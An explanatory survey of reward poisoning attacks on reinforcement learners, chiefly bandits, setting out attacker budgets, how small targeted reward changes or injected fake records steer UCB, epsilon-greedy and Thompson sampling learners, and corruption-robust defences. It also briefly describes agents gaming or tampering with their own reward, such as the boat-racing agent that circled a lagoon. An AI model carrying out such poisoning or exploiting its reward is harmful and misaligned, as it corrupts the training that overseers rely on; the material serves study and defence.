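# Reward poisoning in reinforcement learning: attacker budgets, poisoned steps and the testing of defences

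## What reward poisoning is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the learner or agent, with rewards. The program acts, receives a number that scores the action, and becomes more likely to choose actions that have scored well. In a reward poisoning attack, someone changes these numbers before they reach the learner, so that it learns to act badly or as the attacker wishes. The attacker does not change the learner's code or the environment it acts in.

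Rewards often come from places that outsiders can reach. A recommender system counts clicks, purchases or the time a user lingers, and a chatbot may learn from the mood of the replies it gets, so anybody with enough accounts can send false feedback. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is little evidence, though, of the effect of a measured change to a reward. An attacker can also tamper with rewards inside the system. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how large services choose actions, collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules, which lets an intruder alter the records passed between them. *When Can You Poison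 Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of training on an untrusted simulator.

### Bandits and decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. On each of T steps, the learner picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. An arm might be a news article to show a visitor, or a treatment to give the next patient. Each arm has a fixed mean reward that the learner does not know. The learner has to explore by trying arms that currently look worse, in case their early rewards were low by chance, and it loses some reward by doing so. Regret is the true reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. An arm's gap is the best arm's mean true reward minus its own, so each pull of a worse arm adds that arm's gap to the expected regret. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T because the learner pulls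 worse arms on a shrinking share of steps.

A Markov decision process extends a bandit, which has a single state, to multiple states. The learner sees its current state, acts, and receives a reward. The action also affects which state comes next, according to fixed transition probabilities. The usual toy example is a robot crossing a grid of squares. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state (or a probability to each action), and its value is the total reward the learner can expect from following it.

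### The loop

With an attacker present, each step runs as follows.

1. The learner observes the state, if there is more than one, and chooses an action.
2. The environment produces the true reward, rₜ.
3. The attacker, who sits between environment and learner, adds a change δₜ. It may be positive, negative or zero.
4. The learner receives the observed reward, rₜ + δₜ, and updates on it. Nothing marks the steps that the attacker touched.

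In a decision process, a false reward in one state also distorts the estimated values of the states that lead to it. Q-learning, a standard method that Zhang and colleagues attack, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step it moves one entry towards the observed reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. In a grid world, for example, if the attacker makes one square look bad, the squares that lead to it soon look worse too, even though their own rewards were genuine.

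Suppose a learner chooses between two arms with true mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, a gap of 0.3, and an attacker subtracts 0.4 from the reward whenever the learner pulls the first arm. The observed means are then 0.4 and 0.5. A learner that averages the rewards it receives will explore for a while and then settle on the second arm, which is the correct choice given those rewards. Jun and colleagues prove the general rule for an attack that subtracts a constant from the reward of every arm except a target arm. Against a learner whose regret grows only logarithmically with T, the attack succeeds if and only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the target and another arm.

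The attacker's reduction of 0.4 exceeds the gap of 0.3 between the two arms' means. If the attacker took off only 0.2, the first arm would still average 0.6, and the learner would still end up pulling it. Learning would take longer because the gap would shrink to 0.1. The number of pulls needed to tell two means apart grows with the inverse square of their difference, so the learner would need roughly nine times as many. A reduction of 0.4 would also fail if the attacker could alter only half of the first arm's pulls, since the average would again be 0.6. The attacker needs to change a reward only when the learner pulls the first arm, and a learner that has turned away from an arm seldom pulls it, so steering a bandit can require few changes.

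### Which reward to score

Suppose that over 1,000 steps this learner pulls the first arm 50 times and the second arm 950 times. Its expected true reward is 515, whereas always pulling the first arm would have earned 800, so its regret is 285. Its expected observed reward is 495, and the most it could have expected under the observed means is 500. An evaluator who looked only at the observed figures would see a shortfall of 5 and conclude that the learner was performing very well. Observed reward can also change when true reward does not, since an attacker who added 1 to every reward would raise the observed total by 1,000 without affecting the learner's choices.

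For this reason, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define regret by the true reward rather than the reward the learner received. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, also use true reward in their experiments, training the learner on poisoned rewards and scoring it on the clean ones. This is easy in a simulation, but a deployed system may have no record of the clean rewards. Clean performance, meaning how the learner does when nobody tampers with its rewards, is measured separately from true reward under attack, and a defence can improve one while worsening the other.

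### Neighbouring problems

Random noise also makes observed rewards differ from the underlying means, but ordinary learners cope with it because it averages out over many observations. If noise adds or subtracts 0.4 with equal probability, the first arm in the example still averages 0.8. Everitt and colleagues call corruption the harder problem because the observed reward may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true one. Under poisoning, more data can therefore make the learner more confident that the wrong arm is best.

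A reward can be wrong without an attacker if its designers reward something other than what they want. Everitt and colleagues recount the case of an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward gaming" for an agent's exploitation of such a flaw, and "reward tampering" for an agent's interference with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides tampering according to whether the agent influences the reward function itself or the information about the environment that goes into it.

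Everitt and colleagues treat all of these as corrupt reward, which is fair in that the learner receives an unreliable reward in each case. But the cause and direction of the corruption still matter. An agent that exploits its reward raises the observed reward, whereas in the two-arm example the observed reward falls, to the benefit of a third party with its own aim. Repairing the reward function would have stopped the boat from circling, but it does not stop somebody from altering the function's output.

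The distinction between reward poisoning and reward hacking is not always sharp. *COBALT* (2026) had language models revise their code in response to noisy test cases, and found that even recent models were sensitive to the incorrect feedback. *COBALT* calls this "in-context reward hacking", but since the false feedback came from outside the model, it could equally be called mild, untargeted poisoning.

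An attacker can also target parts of the loop other than the reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four types of attack. A state attack moves the environment into a different state, and an observation attack changes only what the learner perceives. An action attack replaces the learner's action before the environment receives it, and a reward attack changes the reward returned to the learner. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds manipulation of the transition dynamics, which changes where actions lead.

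Action attacks are the easiest to confuse with reward poisoning, because in a bandit they also make an arm look worse than it is. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) notes that an attacker who controls the reward signal can set it to any value, but one who swaps actions can only produce rewards that some arm really gives. In the two-arm example, swapping every pull of the first arm for a pull of the second would make both look like 0.5. Swapping only the first arm's pulls can't make it look worse than the second.

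Delaying rewards is a different kind of borderline case. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that randomly delays or drops rewards without inventing any. It reduced a deep Q-learning agent to near-random play on Atari games. The attack counts as reward poisoning as the loop above defines it, because the reward the learner receives at a given step differs from the one the environment produced at that step.

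### During training and after it

Poisoning is usually a training-time attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it by that stage and reserves the term "evasion" for attacks that modify the inputs of a finished model. An ordinary reinforcement learner finishes training with a fixed policy, which selects actions based on states without using rewards, so falsifying rewards after that point corrupts only the logs. A learner that keeps updating after deployment is, for this purpose, still in training, and it stays exposed for as long as it runs.

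Reward poisoning can also target an agent that learns from its context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks without changing their network parameters, by conditioning on a history of their own actions and observations. This history is part of the model's input, called its context, and usually includes rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats improvement through the context, with the weights fixed, as the defining feature. Sasnauskas and colleagues conclude from this that if the model in effect runs a learning algorithm over its context, an attacker who falsifies rewards during use is attacking that algorithm, even though training has finished. They then trained such a model against simulated attackers.

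Damage to a model's weights should last longer than damage to its context, because the weights stay poisoned until somebody retrains the model, while a new context starts without the false rewards. But an agent that retrieves experience from memory might carry false rewards from one task to the next.

It is not yet clear how much of this applies to general-purpose language models. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and found that the answers improved as the record grew. A model that responds to scores like this should also respond to false ones. But *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that a language model given raw pairs of attempts and rewards does something closer to imitating examples in its prompt than to reinforcement learning. If that is right, falsifying the scores might have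 little effect on such a model, and an attacker might achieve more by altering the recorded attempts. Concern about false scores is better founded for models trained specifically to infer good actions from rewards.

### What a threat model has to settle

No learner can be safe without some limit on the attacker. The observed means of 0.4 and 0.5 in the earlier example could be the true means, with no attacker, or the true means could be 0.8 and 0.5, with an attacker subtracting 0.4 from the first arm's rewards. If the noise is the same, the data are identical in both cases, but the best arm differs. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any true reward function and any corruption of it are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

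A limit on how much the rewards were changed can settle which arm is better. If the learner knew that the attacker had changed no reward by more than 0.04, then, sampling error aside, the first arm's true mean would be at most 0.44 and the second's at least 0.46, so the second arm would be the right choice. A threat model is a set of such assumptions, covering six questions.

- Does the attacker want to force a chosen policy (a targeted attack), or merely to lower the learner's true reward (an untargeted one)?
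- How much does the attacker know, from the full workings of the environment and the learning algorithm (white-box) to little or nothing (black-box), and do its changes depend on the learner's past behaviour, which makes it an adaptive attacker, or only on the current state, action and reward?
- Does the attacker see the action, and usually the reward, before choosing the change (the attack model), or must it fix its changes for the round before seeing which action the learner takes (the corruption model)?
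- What is the total budget C, the cap on the summed size of all changes over the T steps?
- What is the per-step cap b, the largest change allowed to any single reward?
- What is the poisoned fraction ε, the share of steps at which the learner sees a tampered reward?

The total budget, per-step cap and poisoned fraction are separate quantities. In the 1,000-step run above, the attacker made 50 changes of 0.4 each, which requires a total budget of 20, a per-step cap of 0.4 and a poisoned fraction of 5%. The effect also depends on whether the attacker chooses the steps. In that run, it made all 50 changes to rewards from the first arm. If the steps it could change had been picked at random, with a 5% probability at each step, the first arm's observed mean would have dropped by only 0.02.

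Sasnauskas and colleagues limit their attackers by another quantity, the attack-vector norm B. In their basic bandit tests, the attacker chooses one shift for each arm, and B caps the length of the vector of those shifts. Training enforces this cap with a penalty for exceeding it. The attack in the example has the vector (−0.4, 0), whose length is 0.4 whether the learner pulls the first arm 50 times or 50,000, while the summed changes grow from 20 to 20,000. The meanings of the letters vary between papers. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022), for instance, uses C for the number of tampered steps and B for the largest change at any one of them.

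## How a small total budget steers a bandit

An attack uses |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_T| of the total budget C. In the targeted attacks that Jun and colleagues study, the attacker chooses a target arm that is not the best. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) of the T rounds, where o(T) is any quantity whose share of T shrinks to zero as T grows, such as √T or log T. The learner then loses the target's gap in nearly every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If the sum of the changes is also o(T), the average change per round shrinks towards zero while the damage per round stays the same.

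These results assume the attack model, in which the attacker sees the learner's action first. Robust algorithms exist for the corruption model.

### Paying only for pulls of the other arms

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true mean. Whenever the learner pulls an arm that is better than the target, the attacker subtracts the difference between the two means, plus a small margin, from the reward. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The target then appears to be the best arm, and a good learner will find it.

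The attacker needs only a small budget because a good learner rarely pulls arms that look worse. If a learner's regret on any bandit is at most a constant times log T, the expected number of times it pulls a worse arm is at most that bound divided by the arm's gap, which is also a constant times log T. Under attack, every arm except the target looks worse, so this limit applies to all of them. The attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount on each of those pulls and leaves the other rewards alone, so the expected total change also grows only like log T.

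In the earlier two-arm example, with true means of 0.8 and 0.5, the learner pulled the first arm 50 times in 1,000 rounds. The attacker subtracted 0.4 from the reward each time, for a total of 20. If the number of these pulls grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds, it would double to about 100 in a million rounds, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. The total subtracted would then rise to about 40, while the learner's regret would rise from 285 to nearly 300,000.

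The attacker could instead add 0.4 to every reward from the second arm. The observed means would then be 0.8 and 0.9, with the same gap of 0.1 as before, and the learner would behave in much the same way. But the attacker would have to alter 950 rewards in the shorter run, by a total of 380, and the total would be nearly 400,000 in the longer run. If an attack that raises the target arm's rewards succeeds, the learner pulls that arm on almost every round, so the attacker must alter almost every reward and the total change grows linearly with T. Jun and colleagues' simulations showed the same contrast.

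Larger reductions per pull can also make the total reduction smaller. If the attacker took 0.6 off each of the first arm's rewards, the observed gap would be 0.3 instead of 0.1. By the inverse-square rule, the learner would then need about a ninth as many pulls to reject the arm, five or six instead of 50, and the total reduction would fall from 20 to a little over 3. An attacker limited only by a cap on the total therefore does better by making a few big changes.

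An attacker who does not know the arms' mean rewards could subtract the same constant from the reward of every arm but the target. This works only if the constant is larger than the gap between the best arm's mean and the target's. Jun and colleagues tried constants of 1.2 and 0.8 on two arms whose means differed by 1. With 1.2, the learner pulled the target in almost all of the 10,000 rounds.

A constant that is large enough can still be wasteful. If the example had a third arm with a mean of 0.6, subtracting anything over 0.1 from its rewards would push it below the target, but the attacker would have to subtract more than 0.3 from them too. The attacker also can't be sure that its constant is large enough, because it doesn't know the largest difference.

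### Attacking without knowing the means

Jun and colleagues' main contribution is an attack that estimates the information it requires as it runs. They designed one version for each of two standard learners.

The epsilon-greedy learner usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, but in round t it picks an arm at random with probability roughly proportional to 1/t. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to put that arm's observed average two error widths below the target's. An error width is a high-probability limit on how far an observed average can lie from the true mean, and it shrinks as the arm is pulled more. The target's average may fall later, but with high probability it falls by no more than two error widths, so the other arm's average stays below it. The learner then pulls the other arm only when it explores at random,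 which happens about log T times in T rounds. The total subtracted grows with log T multiplied by the sum of the amounts by which the other arms' mean rewards exceed the target's, plus a smaller term for noise.

The second learner, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest sum. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus at round t for an arm with N pulls is 3σ√(log t / N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus grows while an arm goes unpulled, so the learner eventually retries even an arm with a terrible average. The attacker therefore pushes the arm's average down by an extra margin m. The learner returns to the arm only once the bonus exceeds m, so it pulls the arm at most about (9σ²/m²) log T times. The total change to the rewards is again of order log T. If the attacker knows T in advance, it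 can choose a margin proportional to σ√(log T), which reduces the total change to order √(log T).

The simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards, and the worse arm was the target. Over 10,000 rounds, the epsilon-greedy learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attack changed which arm the learner favoured but not how much it explored, and it can have falsified only about six rewards. Over 10 million rounds, the UCB learner pulled the target in all but 2 rounds under attack and 156 times without it. Since the attack leaves the first pull of each arm alone, this implies that a single false reward was enough to steer the learner. These toy problems match the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the theorems but do not show how an attack would fare against a deployed system.

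Other bandit learners share this weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that works against any bandit learner with sublinear regret, without knowing which one is running. The total change it makes to the rewards also grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The paper also covers an attacker who edits stored data. For example, if a news site collects clicks all day and updates its learner at night, an intruder has until the evening to work out the smallest set of edits that will make the learner rank the target first.

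Some bandit learners do not assume that rewards come from fixed distributions, and their guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the rewards. These guarantees concern observed rewards, not true ones, so they do not protect against reward poisoning. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that an attacker with a total budget of o(T) can make any such learner with sublinear regret choose a target arm in T − o(T) of T rounds.

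### How low the cost can go

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could keep the total change to the rewards below log T growth. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an attacker can do this against UCB by using a margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has pulled the non-target arm. The UCB bonus grows only like √(log t), so the wait before each further pull becomes vastly longer. After two pulls, the learner would not return to the arm for more than 10²³ rounds. The number of non-target pulls grows like log log T, and the total change to the rewards grows like √(log T).

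A similar attack works against Thompson sampling, a learner that draws a random plausible value for each arm's mean and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Zuo also proves that no attack on either learner can succeed with a much smaller budget. For instance, if the attacker's budget against UCB is less than roughly the gap plus 0.22σ√(log T), then with 90% probability the learner will pull the better arm in more than one round in 26.

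Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker needs a total budget of at least order log T. This learner explores at random on a fixed schedule, however bad an arm looks, and each visit to a good arm brings another good reward that the attacker has to cancel. UCB and Thompson sampling mostly leave an arm alone once it looks bad, so they can be steered with a smaller budget.

Zuo compared costs over a million rounds, with two arms whose means differed by 1:

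| Noise (standard deviation) | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

In these tests, the learner never pulled the non-target arm more than twice. The attacker changed the rewards by a total of 30.7 over those pulls, an average of at least 15 per pull, while the arms' true mean rewards are 1 and 0. That total is tiny for a million rounds, but anyone who looked at the individual rewards would notice the changes.

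### Why faster learners are cheaper to attack

More generally, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learner's clean regret (its regret when nobody tampers with the rewards) is at most R on every bandit, then a budget of order R is enough to force linear regret on some bandit. The proof, which adapts earlier work, compares two situations that the learner can't tell apart.

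In the first, there is no attacker. One arm always gives a reward of 1/4 and the other always gives 1/8. Each pull of the second arm adds 1/8 to the learner's regret, so a learner with regret of at most R pulls that arm at most 8R times on average. The learner therefore pulls it fewer than 16R times with probability at least one half.

In the second situation, the second arm is the better one, with a true reward of 3/8, but an attacker lowers each of its rewards to 1/8. The learner receives the same rewards as in the first situation and so makes the same choices. The attacker changes each reward from the second arm by 1/4, and with probability at least one half the learner pulls that arm fewer than 16R times, so a budget of 4R lasts for the whole run. The learner pulls the worse arm almost every time and loses 1/8 on each of those pulls.

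With a million rounds and R = 1,000, the attacker needs a budget of 4,000, and the learner's regret is at least 123,000 if the attack lasts. Against a slower learner with R = 10,000, the attacker needs 40,000. A fast learner has low regret because it stops trying an arm after little evidence, so the attacker has only that evidence to falsify. With more arms, the attacker needs an even smaller budget, because it can hide the good rewards on whichever arm the learner tries least.

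R here is a worst case over all clean bandits, and no learner can bring it below order √T, which is much more than the logarithmic budgets above. But the proof uses only the learner's regret in the first situation, so if that regret is logarithmic, a logarithmic budget is enough. The theorem also shows only that the attack works on some bandit, whereas Jun and colleagues' attack works on any bandit with suitable rewards.

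A learner can therefore gain resistance only by accepting more clean regret. An algorithm by He, Zhou and colleagues makes this trade-off explicit. The user sets the attack budget that the algorithm should withstand, and the guaranteed clean regret rises with that setting. If the attacker's real budget is larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

Zuo goes further and replaces the goal of sublinear regret with a competitive ratio, the share of the best possible true reward that the learner collects. One of Zuo's two defences pulls the best-looking arm most of the time, but always keeps a small fixed probability of pulling each of the others. The other uses the arms' average rewards to set the probability of pulling each one, so it pulls worse-looking arms less often but never stops pulling them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker's budget is o(T), either defence can bring the ratio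 as close to 1 as the designer likes, given enough rounds.

Suppose the learner in the two-arm example always gives 5% of its pulls to the arm that looks worse. Without an attacker, it would pull the second arm 50,000 times in a million rounds, for a regret of 15,000, or about 2% of the best possible reward. To keep this learner on the second arm, an attacker would have to take more than 0.3 off each of 50,000 rewards from the first, a total of more than 15,000. Against the ordinary learner, a total of about 40 was enough. The budget the attacker needs has risen to match the regret without an attack, as the general result would suggest.

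Zuo tested the defences on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds, against an attacker with a budget of 1,000. The attacker changed every reward of 1 from the better arm to 0 until its budget ran out. More exploration helped the learner identify the better arm sooner but reduced its reward afterwards.

With 5% exploration, a learner would take about 40,000 rounds to make the 2,000 pulls of the better arm that use up the attacker's budget. It would then need roughly 27,000 more rounds before genuine rewards outweighed the false ones. A budget equal to 1% of the rounds would therefore mislead the learner for two-thirds of the run, even though the long-run guarantee still holds.

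### Adding false records instead of changing true ones

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount, a limitation that Jun and colleagues acknowledge. Many real rewards are clicks or star ratings, which can't change by 15. If the target arm already earns the lowest possible reward, lowering the other arms' rewards can't make it look better than them. Smaller attacks may still work. If the first arm in the example earned a click 80% of the time, an attacker who deleted half its clicks would lower its observed mean to 0.4, and the average change per pull would be the same as before. Zuo notes that learners with sublinear regret remain vulnerable when rewards are bounded, though Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that in tasks with many states, vulnerability depends on the task.

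In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) also object that the usual threat model gives the attacker too much control over genuine feedback and too little freedom to add fake feedback. Someone who wants a recommender to favour a certain restaurant can't intercept the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can open fake accounts and use them to review any restaurant at any time, including ones the system hasn't just recommended.

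In their alternative, fake data injection, the attacker leaves every genuine reward intact and adds false records, each with an arm and a reward within the permitted range. The learner treats a false record as an ordinary pull. Zeng and colleagues measure the attack by the number of false records and by the summed distance between each false reward and its arm's true mean. The second measure is the closest equivalent of the total budget C.

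Suppose the learner in the example has pulled the first arm 50 times, with an average of 0.8, and the lowest permitted reward is 0. Fifty false zeros bring the average down to 0.4. By the second measure, this uses 40 of the attacker's budget, twice as much as subtracting 0.4 from 50 genuine rewards. But the false records also double the arm's count, which shrinks its UCB bonus. Zeng and colleagues prove that once an arm's average is far enough below the target's, UCB will with high probability not pull that arm for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records for it. An attacker who waits until the learner has pulled an arm some multiple of log T times can therefore suppress it for the rest of the run with one batch of false records.

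A sudden flood of bad reviews might look suspicious, so a second version of the attack sends them in small batches. The pauses between batches are short enough that the learner does not return to the arm before the next batch. In both versions, the number of false records for each arm is of order log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rewards. The factor grows when the arm is much better than the target. It also grows without limit as the target's mean approaches the lowest permitted reward, because false rewards can then be only slightly lower than that mean.

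The proof for UCB assumes that the lowest permitted reward is well below the target's mean. With the settings of Zeng and colleagues' own UCB test, the gap must be more than 5, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. They point out that in practice the gap need only exceed the remaining uncertainty about the target at the moment of injection, and by then the learner has usually pulled the target often. The test is therefore evidence that the attack works even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

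That test used ten films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time under either version of the attack. The attacker waits until the learner has chosen each of the other nine films about 346 times before injecting any false records, and those choices account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%. When Zeng and colleagues injected the same records at random times, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time, so the attack depends heavily on timing.

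In a test with ten simulated arms, the attacks on Thompson sampling reached 99.99% with an average of fewer than 18 false records. A variant with no lower limit on its false rewards used nine, one for each non-target arm, so keeping the rewards within bounds only about doubled the number of records. However, this test had a tenth of the noise of the film test, and less noise makes an arm's average easier to shift and keep down.

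The learner in these tests accepts every record, whereas a real platform might filter accounts or audit ratings. The learner also receives genuine feedback only on the arms it pulls. Zeng and colleagues note that unsolicited genuine feedback would dilute the false records, much as constant exploration does in Zuo's defence. If people found the first arm on their own and rated it in 1% of a million rounds, they would add 10,000 genuine ratings with an average of 0.8. To hold the arm's average at 0.4, the attacker would need about 10,000 more false zeros.

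## Whether the attacker sees the action first

The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper knows which arm the learner has pulled before changing the reward. An attacker who must choose the change before knowing the arm usually needs a far larger budget, and some defences work only against attackers with this restriction.

### Two orders of play, two meanings of C

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the corruption model. Each round runs as follows.

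1. The learner sets a probability of pulling each arm.
2. The environment produces a true reward for every arm, including those the learner will not pull.
3. The adversary, who knows these probabilities, the rewards and all earlier pulls, fixes a change for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's altered reward.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies the attack model, in which the attacker sees which arm the learner pulls and then changes only that arm's reward.

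The total budget C limits a different sum in each model. Write δₜ(a) for the change to arm a's reward in round t. In the corruption model, C limits Σₜ maxₐ |δₜ(a)|, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm, even if the learner never pulls that arm. In the attack model, C limits Σₜ |δₜ(aₜ)|, where aₜ is the arm the learner pulls in round t. For the same set of changes, the second sum can't exceed the first. Wang and colleagues warn that the two definitions are not interchangeable, because the order of moves differs between the models.

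In the earlier example, with true means of 0.8 and 0.5, an attacker who saw the pulls took 0.4 off the first arm's reward in 50 of 1,000 rounds, for a total of 20. An attacker who has to commit beforehand doesn't know which rounds those will be and must lower the first arm's reward in all 1,000, for a total of 400, although the learner receives the same false rewards in both cases. Over a million rounds, the totals are about 40 and 400,000.

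This comparison assumes that the learner picks its arms partly at random. UCB picks each arm deterministically from the rewards so far, so an adversary who knows the algorithm and the history can predict the next arm and tamper only when it matters, even though it formally acts before the learner chooses. Lykouris and colleagues give this as the reason standard deterministic learners also fail in the corruption model.

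Which model is realistic depends on what the attacker can see before acting. Building work beside a restaurant, one of Lykouris and colleagues' examples, fits the corruption model because it makes the restaurant less appealing for a while whatever the recommender does. Another of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot searches repeatedly to bring up a rival's advert and then doesn't click on it. The bot can see the advert before it decides whether to click, so the attack model seems to fit this example better, although Lykouris and colleagues use it to motivate the corruption model.

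### Hiding the action

If an adversary must fix its change to an arm's reward before the learner chooses an arm, and the learner pulls that arm with probability p, then on average only a share p of the change reaches the learner. Lykouris and colleagues build a defence on this, starting from an elimination algorithm that pulls all arms in turn and drops any that look clearly worse than another.

If the learner knows C, it runs two copies of the algorithm, a slow one that it uses with probability 1/C in each round and a fast one that it uses otherwise. The adversary's changes amount to no more than 1 on average in the slow copy, however they are spread, so that copy needs only a small allowance for tampering. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. The adversary may mislead the fast copy for a while, but the slow copy eventually corrects it. If there is no adversary,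 the fast copy settles on the best arm quickly and regret stays logarithmic.

A learner that doesn't know C runs about log T copies of its algorithm and uses each roughly half as often as the one before. One copy will be used rarely enough to receive little of the tampering, and its results override those of all the copies used more often. The guarantee is weak, though, because regret can rise to roughly KC times its level without tampering, where K is the number of arms.

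In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) gave an algorithm, BARBAR, for which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The added regret is of order KC, where K is the number of arms and C is the total corruption. BARBAR never drops an arm for good. It divides the run into epochs of increasing length and draws each arm with a fixed probability throughout an epoch. It sets these probabilities using only the previous epoch's rewards, favouring arms that did well, so old tampering has a limited effect on later draws.

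Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the learner pulls one arm with probability 1%, so about 100 times. An attacker who does not see the action first has a budget of 40 and takes 0.004 off that arm's reward in every round. Only about 0.4 of the budget falls on rounds in which the learner pulls the arm, and the arm's average reward drops by 0.004. An attacker who sees the action first can wait for those 100 rounds and take 0.4 off each reward, which lowers the average by 0.4. The same budget has 100 times the effect because all of it falls on rounds in which the learner pulls the arm.

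This protection disappears once the attacker can see the action, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the robust algorithms for unknown corruption do not carry over to the attack model. Zuo's random exploration does work against an attacker who sees the pulls, but it relies on pulling every arm often, not on secrecy.

### Widening the error margins

Another defence makes no attempt to hide anything. If the changes to an arm's rewards add up to at most C, then after N pulls they can have moved the arm's average by at most C/N. A learner that knows C can add this amount to the usual margin for chance. The calculation is the same whether or not the attacker saw the pulls, so the defence works in both models. Lykouris and colleagues proposed it for corruption, and Wang and colleagues extended it to attacks:

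1. Treat every arm as a candidate.
2. Pull each candidate once and update its average observed reward.
3. Calculate the margin √(log(2KT/q)/N) + C/N, where N is the number of times the learner has pulled each candidate and q is the probability of failure it accepts.
4. Drop every candidate whose average is more than two margins below the highest average.
5. Go back to step 2, until T rounds have passed.

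In the same two-arm example, with a million rounds, a budget of 400 and q = K/T (the value Wang and colleagues use to bound expected regret), the attacker turns every reward from the first arm into 0. If we ignore chance variation in the averages, this uses 0.8 units of budget per pull, so the budget lasts for 500 pulls. By then the first arm's average is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

Ordinary elimination leaves out the C/N term, so its margin after 500 pulls is about 0.24. The difference of 0.5 is just over two margins, so it drops the first arm and never pulls it again. Its regret by the end of the run is nearly 300,000. The robust learner's margin is 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04, so it keeps both arms. The attacker's budget is used up, and the first arm's average recovers as genuine rewards come in. After about 7,000 pulls of each arm, that average is 0.74, the margin has shrunk to 0.12, and the robust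 learner drops the second arm. Its total regret is about 2,100.

This caution increases regret even when there is no attacker. With C set to 400, the learner needs about 5,200 pulls of each arm to drop the second one, for a regret of about 1,600. Ordinary elimination would need about 1,260 pulls of each arm, for a regret of about 380. If the attacker's real budget is larger than C, the learner may still drop the best arm and incur linear regret.

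The extra regret is of order KC, where K is the number of arms. The allowance for tampering adds on the order of C/gap pulls of each worse arm, and each of those pulls loses the gap, so each arm adds regret of order C. Lykouris and colleagues' original theorem divided C by the gap, though they remark later in the paper that this is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues give the sharper proof.

In *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) use the same widened margin where the arms form a continuum, such as all possible prices for a product, and neighbouring arms have similar mean rewards. They consider this margin too pessimistic in practice when C is large, because C/N is then much larger than the margin for chance. They suggest capping C/N at 1, because no single change in their setting exceeds 1 and so the average can't move by more than 1.

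### What it costs not to know the budget

Wang and colleagues compare the best guarantees for the two models. Each entry below shows how regret grows, leaving out constants, gaps and some logarithmic factors.

| | Corruption model | Attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows C | log T + C | log T + KC |
| Learner does not know C | log² T + C | √(KT) + KC² |

The entry for unknown corruption is a stronger bound than the one Gupta and colleagues proved, which has a KC term. They left open whether the K could be removed in general. For the stronger bound, Wang and colleagues cite both the Gupta paper and a later one.

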